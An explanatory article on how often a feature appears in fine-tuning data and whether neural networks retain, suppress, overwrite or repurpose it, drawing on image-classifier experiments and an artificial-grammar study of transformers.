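# How often a feature appears in fine-tuning data, and whether a neural network keeps it

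## Features, frequency and four possible outcomes of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a neural network on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, after a long first phase called pretraining. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant, or a general image classifier into one for medical scans. Some properties of text or images that the network learned to represent in pretraining appear rarely or never in the new data. Whether the network keeps representing them depends partly on how often they appear, but also on the weights they share with other properties, the optimizer and the length of training.

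### The basic terms

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the finished network runs. Activations are the numbers a layer computes from an input, so they change with the input.

In pretraining, an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts a language model's weights so that the model predicts the next token more accurately. A token is a word, part of a word or, in code, a stretch of indentation. For each batch of text, the optimizer uses the gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise if each weight increased. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate sets the size of that step. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on different data. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on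 Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for training on a smaller dataset at a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average, as is common in practice.

Suppose a model pretrained on public code can continue a file indented with either tabs or spaces. A company then fine-tunes it on its own files, which are all indented with spaces. The relevant property is "this file indents with tabs". To predict how the next line begins, the network has to carry this fact about the file forward from earlier lines, whereas it can read the presence of a tab character off the token itself.

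Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They took Python files from GitHub and converted indentation of tabs, or of two, three or eight spaces, to four spaces, without changing what the programs do. They discarded files that did not parse or still contained an old style, which left 835,104 of 902,051. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, on these files for 30,000 steps, about one pass through the data. They tracked how often the models still wrote the removed styles and how the models' activations responded to code in those styles. The output changed clearly before the activations did only in limited cases, so there is still little evidence that these are separate stages in code models.

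A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The field has no agreed definition beyond that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and provisionally adopts one. Its geometric picture is more widely useful. A layer's activations form a point in a high-dimensional space, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction for feature 1. For example, activations on tab-indented files would lie further along some direction W_tab than activations on space-indented files.

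A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was present only rarely, the network represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so this causes little error. If large networks work the same way, a rare feature will seldom have weights to itself, which strongly affects what fine-tuning does to it.

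A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that tests whether activations carry a given feature. To build one for tabs, a researcher could run a thousand tab-indented files and a thousand space-indented files through the model and record one layer's activations at the end of a line. The researcher then fits the classifier to tell the two groups apart and tests it on fresh files. High accuracy means that the information is there and easy to extract, but not that later layers use it. The files that supply the activations are the probing data, and they need not resemble the fine-tuning data.

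Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to name the feature in advance. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer of the original network, with only a few of its own internal units active at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines it as an overcomplete dictionary-learning model. The activations h are approximately a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the directions d outnumber the dimensions of h and all but a few of the coefficients a are zero. If one coefficient is large on tab-indented files and zero elsewhere, a researcher may label that dictionary entry the tab feature, though the label remains a guess about what the entry responds to.

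Feature frequency, written p below, is the share of training examples (or tokens) in which a feature is present. The choice of unit changes p. If one file in a hundred uses tabs, and a tenth of the tokens in such a file are indentation, then p is 0.01 by file and 0.001 by token. A short script can count tabs, but the entries in a sparse autoencoder don't appear in the text, so researchers count their activations instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the share of samples on which the entry's highest activation passes a fixed threshold, so the frequency depends on the threshold. A rare feature is one the network learned in pretraining and that has a small p in the fine-tuning data; for an absent feature, p is zero.

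### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

After fine-tuning on space-indented files, the tab feature counts as retained if the model still represents a file's indentation style and uses it to continue tab-indented files with tabs. It counts as suppressed if the activations still distinguish the two styles but the model writes spaces in both cases. It is overwritten if the distinction can no longer be recovered from the activations, and repurposed if the direction that used to mark tabs now activates on different inputs, perhaps deeply nested blocks.

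| Outcome | Output on a tab-indented file | Probe for tabs | Relearning once tabs return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Tabs | Accurate | Nothing to relearn |
| Suppressed | Spaces | Accurate | Usually much faster than in a model that never learned tabs |
| Overwritten | Spaces | At chance, even after refitting | About as slow as in a model that never learned tabs |
| Repurposed | Either | The old probe responds to the wrong inputs | Either |

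The output shows only whether the model still writes tabs. A model that has stopped may still have the feature intact, and a probe can show this. A probe fitted before fine-tuning can fail afterwards just because the information has moved to another direction, so a fair test of whether the feature is lost requires fitting a new probe to the new activations. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to a network's features as a whole. It measures feature distortion as the error on the pretraining task after the output weights are readjusted to that task. Because those weights are the best available, the remaining error reflects the quality of the features.

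Relearning speed is another way to check whether a fine-tuned model has kept a feature. The researcher trains the model on the old data again, which Jain and colleagues call reverse fine-tuning, and counts the steps until the old behaviour returns. The count means little without a control, so Jain and colleagues compare it with the count for a model whose pretraining data lacked the feature. A randomly initialised network is a poorer control. When Luo and colleagues removed French from a bilingual model, they found that a network pretrained only on English learned French faster than a random one, because the languages share structure. A fine-tuned model that relearns French faster than a random network, but no faster than the English-only one, may therefore have kept nothing specific to French.

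Slow relearning is also weaker evidence of a lost feature than it seems. In networks that Luo and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar, relearning began to slow while a linear probe could still read the relevant features almost perfectly. Continued fine-tuning had made the removed options less and less probable, and relearning had to reverse this before they could reappear.

Repurposing can go undetected in both the model's output and the relearning test. To detect it, a researcher has to fix a direction and compare the inputs that activate it before and after fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) followed a model through fine-tuning on four tasks, including mathematics problems and tool use. The raw activations barely changed direction, and their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. The sparse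 autoencoder's representation of those activations changed a great deal, especially in deeper layers, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 entries. This is consistent with repurposing but may overstate it, because an autoencoder switches entries on and off, and a small shift in the activations can flip an entry that was already close to its threshold.

### How frequency sets the speed of change

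Suppose that a weight serves the tab feature and nothing else. When a training example contains tabs, the weight receives a gradient g, and when it does not, the gradient is zero. The expected gradient per example is then

p × g + (1 − p) × 0 = p × g.

With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, the weight moves by ηpg per step on average, so a change of size Δ takes Δ / (ηpg) steps. Suppose η is 0.01, g stays at 1 and Δ is 1. The change then takes 100/p steps, which is 200 if half of the examples contain tabs (p = 0.5) and 10,000 if one in a hundred does (p = 0.01). If no examples contain tabs, the change never happens. With one example per step, the weight needs about 100 examples with tabs in both of the first two cases, but it takes more steps to reach that number when tabs are rare.

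Real gradients shrink as a weight nears its best value. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner et al., 2024) treats a simple case in which the gradient is proportional to the remaining distance. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηp)ᵗ of the distance is left, where η is the learning rate and p is the fraction of examples containing the feature. With η = 0.01, halving the distance takes about 138 steps at p = 0.5 and about 6,900 at p = 0.01, so the rarer feature still takes about fifty times as many steps.

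If something else in training damages the tab feature, each tab-indented file in the data produces a gradient that helps restore it, and the average correction is proportional to p. A rare feature's own examples therefore change it slowly, and they also do little to correct damage from elsewhere. A feature that is absent from the data gets no correction of this kind.

Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, weakens the proportionality. It divides each update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, computed as the square root of a running average of their squares. In the idealised version that Kunstner and colleagues analyse, every step uses the exact average gradient. The factor p then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the change in the example takes 100 steps at any frequency above zero. When examples arrive one at a time, p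 cancels only partly. The squared gradient averages p, its root is √p, and the average step becomes η × p/√p, or η√p. As long as the running average spans several appearances of the feature, the change takes roughly 141 steps at p = 0.5 and 1,000 at p = 0.01, a sevenfold gap instead of a fiftyfold one.

Adam-type optimizers add a bias against rare tokens. In the output layer, a rare token's score gets a small push down on most steps and a large push up when the token occurs. The optimizer divides each push by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. This average is highest right after the token occurs, so the division shrinks the large push most. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, solved this exactly for RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum, and for tokens that arrive at regular intervals. The predicted probability settles at about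 77% of the true frequency when the gap between arrivals equals the optimizer's averaging window, and at about 3% when the gap is ten times as long. Plain gradient descent has no such bias in the same model. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that, in small language models trained on simple stories, the newer optimizer Muon improved on rare tokens faster than either gradient descent or Adam. A feature's frequency therefore predicts little about how fast a network learns it unless the optimizer is also known.

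### How an absent feature can still change

The zero in the calculation also occurs in real models. An input embedding is the list of weights that a language model looks up for a particular token, and if that token never occurs in the training data, those weights receive no gradient. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained existing language models further on new text and checked which weights ever received a gradient. In five settings with separate input and output embeddings, between 34.8% and 51.2% of the input-embedding weights never did.

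Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved a similar result for a two-layer linear network. Fine-tuning leaves the first layer's response unchanged in every input direction that the training data lack. The output in those directions can still go wrong, because the second layer changes. Suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and all three weights start at 1. It is fine-tuned in very small steps on data where x₂ is always zero and the right answer is 4x₁. Training raises v and b₁ together until both equal 2, while b₂ stays at 1. The output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 then doubles from 1 to 2 because v has doubled.

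That is a small case of the most general indirect route, through weights that an absent feature shares with features that are present. A weight that helps represent tabs and track nesting depth receives gradients from every file. The network's size affects how much harm this does. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of tasks and withheld a rare task for long stretches. Narrow networks lost what they had learned of the rare task as updates for the frequent tasks resumed, while wide networks kept more of it.

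Features can compete at the output layer even if they don't overlap. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so training that makes four spaces more likely makes a tab less likely, even if no tab ever occurs in the fine-tuning data. In the models that Han and colleagues examined, every output-embedding weight had received some gradient, unlike the untouched input embeddings.

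The remaining way a network can lose a feature is slow drift. Each batch is a random sample, so the gradient varies around its average, and over many steps this noise accumulates in shared weights even when the model has nothing left to learn. Many training runs also use weight decay, which multiplies weights by a number slightly below one at every step, including weights used only for tabs. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 37% of its size in 100,000 steps.

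## Image classifiers fine-tuned on half of their classes

A simple way to make a feature absent from the fine-tuning data is to take an image classifier that already recognises many classes of object and fine-tune it on images of only some of them. Then p is zero for the missing classes and for any feature that only they have, but features they share with the remaining classes still occur.

### A large drop in accuracy

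*Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem because it arises in practice. In its first months at a new site, a camera trap photographs only the animals that happen to pass. A classifier fine-tuned on those pictures must still recognise other species that turn up later.

Their main test used Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on one style. They then fine-tuned it on 30 of the classes in another style and tested it on all 65 in that style. Averaged over six pairs of styles, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the 35 absent classes from 65.7% to 22.4%, and accuracy over all classes from 63.9% to 53.5%.

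Fine-tuning on only some classes can cause dangerous errors. Tu and colleagues picked six pairs of look-alike fungi, with one toxic and one harmless species in each pair. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, on the harmless species only. Accuracy on the harmless fungi rose from 23.3% to 63.3%, but the share of toxic fungi that the network labelled harmless rose from 46.7% to 96.7%.

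Tu and colleagues interpreted the drop as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities through new training. They also found that the fine-tuned network's features had collapsed into fewer dimensions. Their best remedy combined several changes to training, including a penalty on this collapse, and brought absent-class accuracy on Office-Home back to 66.5%. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether fine-tuning overwrote the features of the absent classes or only suppressed them.

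### Testing the features without the output layer

A year later, many of the same researchers took up that question in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). They separated the network into two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a vector of activations z. The output layer holds one weight vector w for each class and computes the product w·z, called the class's logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

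In their main experiment, Mai and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned it on one of two datasets that show the same classes in other styles. ImageNet-R has paintings, embroidery and other renditions of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-S has sketches of all 1,000. They chose half of the dataset's classes at random, fine-tuned the network on those for 50 epochs (passes through the data) using gradient descent with momentum, and tested it on all of the dataset's classes in the new style. They repeated the experiment on Office-Home and, with CLIP, on eight datasets from the VTAB benchmark.

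Averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, accuracy on the fine-tuning classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

To test the features alone, Mai and colleagues used a nearest-class-mean classifier. They set aside some labelled images of every class, including the absent ones, averaged the feature vectors of each class, and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This method doesn't use the output layer, so it is in effect a probe refitted after fine-tuning. Its accuracy on images from the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%, even though it could also assign those images to the fine-tuning classes.

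So the network correctly classified about one in 28 images from the absent classes, although its features were good enough to identify half of those images. The absent classes fit the definition of suppressed features, and the features that distinguish them had improved. The gain was much smaller on Office-Home, from 73.7% to 75.8%, where the pretrained features already separated the classes well.

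### One damaged factor out of two

The output layer turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Let A be the sum of the exponentiated logits over the absent classes, and F the same sum over the fine-tuning classes. The probability of an absent class c then splits into two factors:

p(c) = A / (A + F) × exp(logit of c) / A.

The left factor is the probability that the image belongs to *any* absent class. The right factor is the probability that it belongs to c, given that it belongs to some absent class.

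Suppose a network has been fine-tuned on dogs and mugs but not on wolves or bowls. For a picture of a bowl, it computes logits of 5 for mug, 3 for dog, 2 for bowl and −1 for wolf. The right factor for bowl is 0.95, so the network separates bowls from wolves very well. But the left factor is only 0.04, and the network answers "mug".

Mai and colleagues measured the right factor by restricting the network's choices to the absent classes. Accuracy on this easier task rose from 24.6% to 37.9% on ImageNet-R and from 29.6% to 55.2% on ImageNet-S. The left factor fell as fine-tuning continued, so it accounted for nearly all of the damage.

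The gradient of the usual training loss explains the pattern. For each training image with features z, gradient descent at learning rate η changes the weight vector of an absent class c by −η p(c) z. This lowers the logit of c on similar images, and the fine-tuning data contains no images of c to raise it again. The same images update all the absent classes, so their weight vectors move in nearly the same direction and their logits fall together, while the differences between them remain. Tokens missing from a language model's training text are affected the same way in its output layer. Mai and colleagues confirmed that the directions were similar. They also measured how well fine-tuning preserved the relationships between the weight vectors of different classes, on a scale where 1 means no change. The absent classes scored 0.998 or higher on both ImageNet variants and Office-Home, and the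 fine-tuning classes scored about 0.97 to 0.98.

If the absent logits are all too low by a similar amount, adding one constant γ to each should help. The constant multiplies A by exp(γ) and cancels out of the right factor, so only the damaged factor changes. With γ = 4, the bowl's logit becomes 6, which is higher than the mug's 5.

Choosing γ is difficult without images of the absent classes. One method that Mai and colleagues tried sets γ to the average gap, on the fine-tuning images, between the logits of absent classes and those of incorrect fine-tuning classes. Another withholds some of the fine-tuning classes to simulate absent ones, fine-tunes on the rest, and picks the γ that balances accuracy between the two groups. They also searched for the best γ using the test labels, which no user would have, to see how much a constant could achieve. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged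 over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S.

| Network | Fine-tuning classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned on half of the classes | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 |
| The same, γ from the average gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 |
| The same, γ from simulated absence | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| The same, best γ on the test labels | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

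Even the crude gap estimate raises absent-class accuracy above its level before fine-tuning, while lowering accuracy on the other classes by one point. On Office-Home, the same estimate recovers only about half of the loss (44.9%, compared with 65.5% before fine-tuning), and the best constant reaches 66.9%. A constant can therefore undo the suppression, but training on images of the absent classes works better, giving 69.8% on the ImageNet variants and 82.9% on Office-Home.

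### Why the features of absent classes move

It is less obvious why the features of absent classes should improve when no image of them takes part in training. Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they derive for a network with two linear layers. The first layer is a matrix U that turns an input x into features z = Ux. For a batch of N training examples x₁, x₂, …, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of example i. Since those features are Uxᵢ, the gradient with respect to U is the average of gᵢxᵢᵀ, and one step of gradient descent gives

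U ← U − (η/N) Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ.

Now take an image x of an absent class. Multiplying both sides by x shows what the step does to its features:

z ← z − (η/N) Σ gᵢ (xᵢ·x).

The product xᵢ·x measures how similar the absent example x is to fine-tuning example i. Fine-tuning therefore moves the absent example's features in the same directions it pushes the features of the fine-tuning examples, and the most similar examples have the most influence.

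A case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let U start as the identity matrix, so that features equal inputs, and let η/N be 0.1. The batch holds a dog at (1, 0) and a mug at (0, 1). To separate them, the loss asks the dog's features to move along (2, −1) and the mug's along (−1, 2); these are −g₁ and −g₂. A wolf at (0.8, 0.2) has similarity 0.8 to the dog and 0.2 to the mug, so it moves by

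0.1 × [0.8 × (2, −1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2)] = (0.14, −0.04).

| Image | In the batch? | Features before | Change | Features after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | (1, 0) | (0.20, −0.10) | (1.20, −0.10) |
| Mug | Yes | (0, 1) | (−0.10, 0.20) | (−0.10, 1.20) |
| Wolf | No | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.14, −0.04) | (0.94, 0.16) |
| Bowl | No | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.07, 0.17) | (0.03, 1.07) |

The distance between wolf and bowl grows from 0.99 to 1.29, although neither was in the batch. Mai and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a small network and four classes of points in the plane. After they fine-tuned the network on two of the classes, each of the other two had moved along with the fine-tuning class nearest to it, and all four were still distinguishable.

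The wolf and the bowl gain because they differ in the same way as the dog and the mug. The equation doesn't predict a gain for two absent classes that differ in some other way, and training may shrink a difference that isn't needed to tell the fine-tuning classes apart. The explanation also assumes that a change of style affects similar classes in similar ways. This fits what Mai and colleagues found when they fine-tuned on 118 classes of dog sketches. The network still improved on the remaining classes, but by less than after fine-tuning on a random selection, presumably because sketches of dogs don't help much with sketches of dissimilar things such as trucks.

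Similarity can also reduce accuracy. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one image dataset and tested it on others, accuracy fell most on the datasets most similar to the fine-tuning dataset. The equation predicts large movement in such cases, but its direction depends on the gradients.

### Why freezing the output layer made the features worse

If fine-tuning damages the output layer, one remedy is to freeze that layer and train only the feature extractor. Tu and colleagues recommended this, and on Office-Home it raised accuracy for the classes left out of fine-tuning from 22.4% to 43.4%.

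Mai and colleagues found that freezing the output layer improved the network's predictions but made its features worse, as measured by nearest-class-mean accuracy on the absent classes. On the ImageNet variants, this accuracy was 36.3% with a frozen output layer and 50.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. On Office-Home, it was 69.5% with a frozen output layer, below the pretrained network's 73.7%.

Mai and colleagues hypothesise that when the classifier weights are frozen, the pressure to lower the logits of absent classes changes the features instead. The logit of an absent class is w·z, where w is the class's weight vector and z is the image's feature vector. In ordinary fine-tuning w can change, and the pressure fades once it has changed enough. With w frozen, the network can lower the logit only by changing z, so training pushes the features of every image away from the directions the network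 needs to recognise absent classes. They did not test this mechanism directly, but it follows from the loss and accounts for both results.

Freezing the feature extractor and training only the output layer leaves the features unchanged. On the ImageNet variants, this keeps nearest-class-mean accuracy at 32.5%, so it prevents both the damage and the gain that come from changing the features.

### Conditions under which the features get worse

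Mai and colleagues got good results in a setting where the output layer already covered every class and the test images came from the same source as the fine-tuning images. The network also still needed many different features to tell apart the classes left in the fine-tuning data. Most of the contrary evidence comes from experiments where one of these conditions doesn't hold.

This setup differs from that of Kumar and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning distorts features, mainly in the output layer. Their proof relies on the same kind of update, which changes features only along input directions that occur in the training data. But they attach a new output layer with random weights, as developers do when the task has new labels. While that layer is still wrong, it produces large gradients that change the features in unhelpful ways. In their theory, the lower bound on the error outside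 the training data grows with the distance between the initial output layer and the ideal one.

They therefore train the output layer alone before they fine-tune the whole network. They call this first step linear probing, though here it is meant to solve the task, not to test the features. With this step, the features moved about a twentieth as far on a dataset of animal photographs. The table below gives their average accuracies in percent on test images like the training data and on ten datasets that differ from it, such as photographs when the network was trained on sketches.

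| Method | Similar test images | Different test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training the output layer first reduced accuracy when classes were missing from the fine-tuning data. In the Office-Home experiments of Tu and colleagues, it lowered absent-class accuracy from 22.4% to 15.6%. The output layer was already good, and extra training on 30 classes probably only lowered the absent classes' logits further before the features began to adapt. Training the output layer first is therefore useful when that layer is new and the data cover all its classes.

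Mai and colleagues test classes that are absent from the fine-tuning data, but in a style that is present, so features that help with sketches of dogs can help with sketches of wolves. Kumar and colleagues instead test the same classes in a different style. Mai and colleagues don't test whether a network fine-tuned on sketches still recognises photographs, and the results of Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may do so less well. Torr, Dokania and colleagues (2025) observed in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that large pretrained models also commonly get worse at other tasks when they are fine-tuned.

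The source of the images matters even within one task. In iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, the fine-tuning images come from an earlier period than the test images, and the animals and scenery change with the seasons. Fine-tuning on it didn't improve the features, and nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent species went from 32.0% to 31.8%. When the network had to choose only among absent species, its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, a loss that adding a constant to those species' scores could not have repaired. Nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes also fell slightly on some ordinary datasets, in two of the six Office-Home pairs and three of the eight VTAB datasets. The largest drop was on a set of flower species, from 92.1% to 88.5%.

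The good results also depended on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, they held at learning rates from 0.01 to 10 times the default, but with Adam and other adaptive optimizers, they held only when the learning rate and weight decay were small.

The worst damage occurs when the new data contain a cue so easy that the network can classify the images without its old features. In *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, until they made no errors on the training images. They then added a small coloured square to each of these images, with one colour per class, and continued training. Accuracy on images without squares dropped to chance. They call this feature erosion and also observed it in networks trained on ImageNet.

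Every image in this experiment still showed its bird or truck, so the old features had not become rare, and frequency can't explain their loss. The product p × g sets how fast training restores a damaged feature. Here p had not fallen, but g was close to zero once the squares predicted the labels perfectly, so training did little to repair the damage from new updates.

The evidence points to overwriting more than to suppression. On images without squares, the activations in most layers were almost completely different from those before fine-tuning, and in each layer they occupied far fewer dimensions. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained the network on the original images again, it learned them more slowly than a new network would and reached a lower accuracy in the same amount of training. Slow relearning is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with the other measurements. The damage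 may have been worse because the researchers kept the hyperparameters of the original training, whereas fine-tuning normally uses a much lower learning rate. Squares on only a modest share of the images caused some forgetting.

A feature may also be missing before fine-tuning begins. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, give a small example with two features. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two groups, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest of the four points. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive if the first feature exceeds 0.5" classifies the other three correctly without using the second feature. A network that favours solutions with few features will learn only the first. Suppose a later task contains only (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0,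 1). The second feature would solve it, but the network hasn't learned that feature, even though all three points were in the pretraining data.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in published experiments on images with an irrelevant cue that matched the label 99% of the time. Networks pretrained on these images and then given a new output layer trained on balanced data reached 94% on one dataset and 81% on another. Networks trained directly on balanced data reached 97% and 90%. Researchers who find a feature missing after fine-tuning therefore need to check that the pretrained network had it. Mai and colleagues checked by running their nearest-class-mean test on both the pretrained and the fine-tuned network.

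### Rare classes

Absent classes are the extreme case. With rare classes the evidence is thinner, and it doesn't show a simple link between frequency and forgetting.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two image networks on scans of the retina. The most common of the seven diagnoses had 56 times as many images as the rarest overall, and about 45 times as many in the training data. They counted a training image as forgotten when the network classified it correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next. This measures forgetting within a single training run, so it concerns newly learned labels, not features from pretraining.

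Class size did not predict forgetting. Their rank correlation was 0.00 for one network and −0.18 for the other, and with seven classes neither value is distinguishable from chance. The smallest class, blocked retinal arteries, had 19 training images, and a ResNet-18 never forgot 87.5% of them after first getting them right. That share was 34.2% for blocked retinal veins, which had 72 images, and 58.0% for the largest class, which had 858.

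These figures are limited evidence about the effect of frequency, because Daga and Ramu drew images of rare classes more often to compensate for the imbalance. The rare classes had few distinct images, but the network saw every class about equally often, so p was roughly the same for all. Daga and Ramu also found no effect of class size on a set of 200 bird species, where they used no such correction. But those classes had between 41 and 60 images each, too narrow a range to show much about rarity.

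*FOGO* (2026), which introduces an optimizer of that name, ran an experiment without this correction. It removed 90% of the training images from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and measured forgetting as the drop in a class's accuracy from its best value so far. Forgetting of the rare classes was about six points lower with FOGO than with Adam or Muon on the same data. The optimizer therefore affects how much a network forgets at a given frequency, as well as how fast it learns.

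Forgetting also varies between classes that appear equally often. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) studied networks that learn new classes in stages while replaying a few stored images of the old ones. Some old classes were forgotten far more than others, even though each had the same number of stored images. This may be because some classes are easier to confuse. Among the birds in Daga and Ramu's study, the species with the most forgetting included the California gull and Forster's tern, which have close lookalikes in the dataset, while the network never forgot a blue jay it had learned. Daga and Ramu did not measure resemblance independently of the network, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

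## A grammar with some of its rules removed

The experiments on image classifiers mostly compare a network before and after fine-tuning, and nobody can list all the features such a network uses. Luo and colleagues avoided both problems by using an artificial language. They generated its grammar, so they knew which features a network needed to predict the text. They also measured their networks at up to 280 points during as many as ten million steps of fine-tuning. The networks soon stopped using the removed rules when writing, but they could still read text that followed them for orders of magnitude more steps.

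### The Random Hierarchy Model

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of grammars. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues designed it in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) to imitate the nested structure of language and images. A sequence starts as a single symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces it with two symbols from the level below, more rules replace those, and so on down to the tokens. Each symbol has m equally likely rules, which give it m different expansions, called synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the top symbol.

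Here is a miniature grammar with m = 2. P, Q and R are the top symbols, A, B and C are the middle ones, and x, y and z are the tokens.

| Symbol | Rule kept in fine-tuning | Rule deleted for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| P | A B | C C |
| Q | B C | A A |
| R | C A | B B |
| A | x y | z z |
| B | y x | x x |
| C | z y | y z |

In this grammar, P can expand to A B, A to x y or z z, and B to y x, which gives the sequence x y y x or z z y x. To predict what comes next, a network has to learn that x y and z z both stand for A, even though A never appears in the text.

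For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues randomly keep m_keep of the m rules for each symbol at every level and delete the rest. In the miniature grammar, m_keep is 1, which leaves only three of the 24 valid sequences: x y y x, y x z y and z y x y. The deleted rules drop to frequency zero, and the kept ones become twice as frequent. The network has nothing new to learn. It still needs the symbol A, which has only lost one way of being written, much as a file converted from tabs to spaces keeps the same nested blocks.

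The main experiments use four levels of rules, 24 symbols per level and sequences of 16 tokens. With six rules per symbol (m = 6), the full grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences. Keeping three rules per symbol leaves about 344 million. The networks are transformers with 12.6 million weights, the type of network behind most language models. Luo and colleagues pretrained them for a million steps on batches of 128 fresh sequences, using Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001. They kept that rate for fine-tuning and used no weight decay except where they tested its effect.

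### How to measure writing and reading separately

The deleted-rule share is the fraction of symbols at each level that expand by a deleted rule in the network's output. To measure it, Luo and colleagues generate 8,192 sequences from the network at each checkpoint and parse them with the full grammar. If fine-tuning removes half of the rules, the share starts at one half.

The representation overlap, q^R, measures whether the network still treats a deleted rule as a synonym of the kept ones. Take the sequence x y y x and its twin z z y x, which differ only in how they write A. For each one, Luo and colleagues record the activations at the second-to-last token, from which the network predicts the last. They standardise each of the d activations, multiply the two lists entry by entry and take the average:

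q^R = (1/d) × E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)].

Here x is the original sequence, R is the swap, ĥ is the list of standardised activations and E is the average over many sequences and swaps. A value of 1 means the swap makes no difference. After pretraining, q^R is close to 1. This agrees with what Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues found, that deep networks learn such data by becoming insensitive to exchanges of synonyms. As a lower reference point, Luo and colleagues replace A with a different symbol, such as B. If q^R falls to that level, the network distinguishes z z from x y as strongly as it distinguishes two different symbols.

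The third measure is the loss on the last token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct token. Luo and colleagues compute it on three families of test sequences.

| Test family | Miniature example | What a low loss requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kept rules only | x y y x | Continuing with kept rules |
| Deleted rules only | y z y z | Continuing with deleted rules |
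| Deleted rules in the context | z z y x | Reading a deleted rule, then continuing with kept ones |

The last family tests recognition separately from generation. A network that has stopped generating z z can still do well on z z y x if it recognises the first two tokens as A.

### Early suppression and late loss

In the main experiment, the deleted-rule share fell from one half to near zero at every level, first at the bottom and last at the top. q^R stayed close to 1 throughout. It began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time for all three levels that Luo and colleagues measured.

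The losses followed the same two stages. The loss on sequences made of deleted rules rose early and kept rising. When deleted rules appeared only in the context, the loss at first fell along with the loss on kept rules, then stayed near its lowest possible value until q^R began to drop. So for most of the run, the deleted rules were suppressed in the sense defined earlier.

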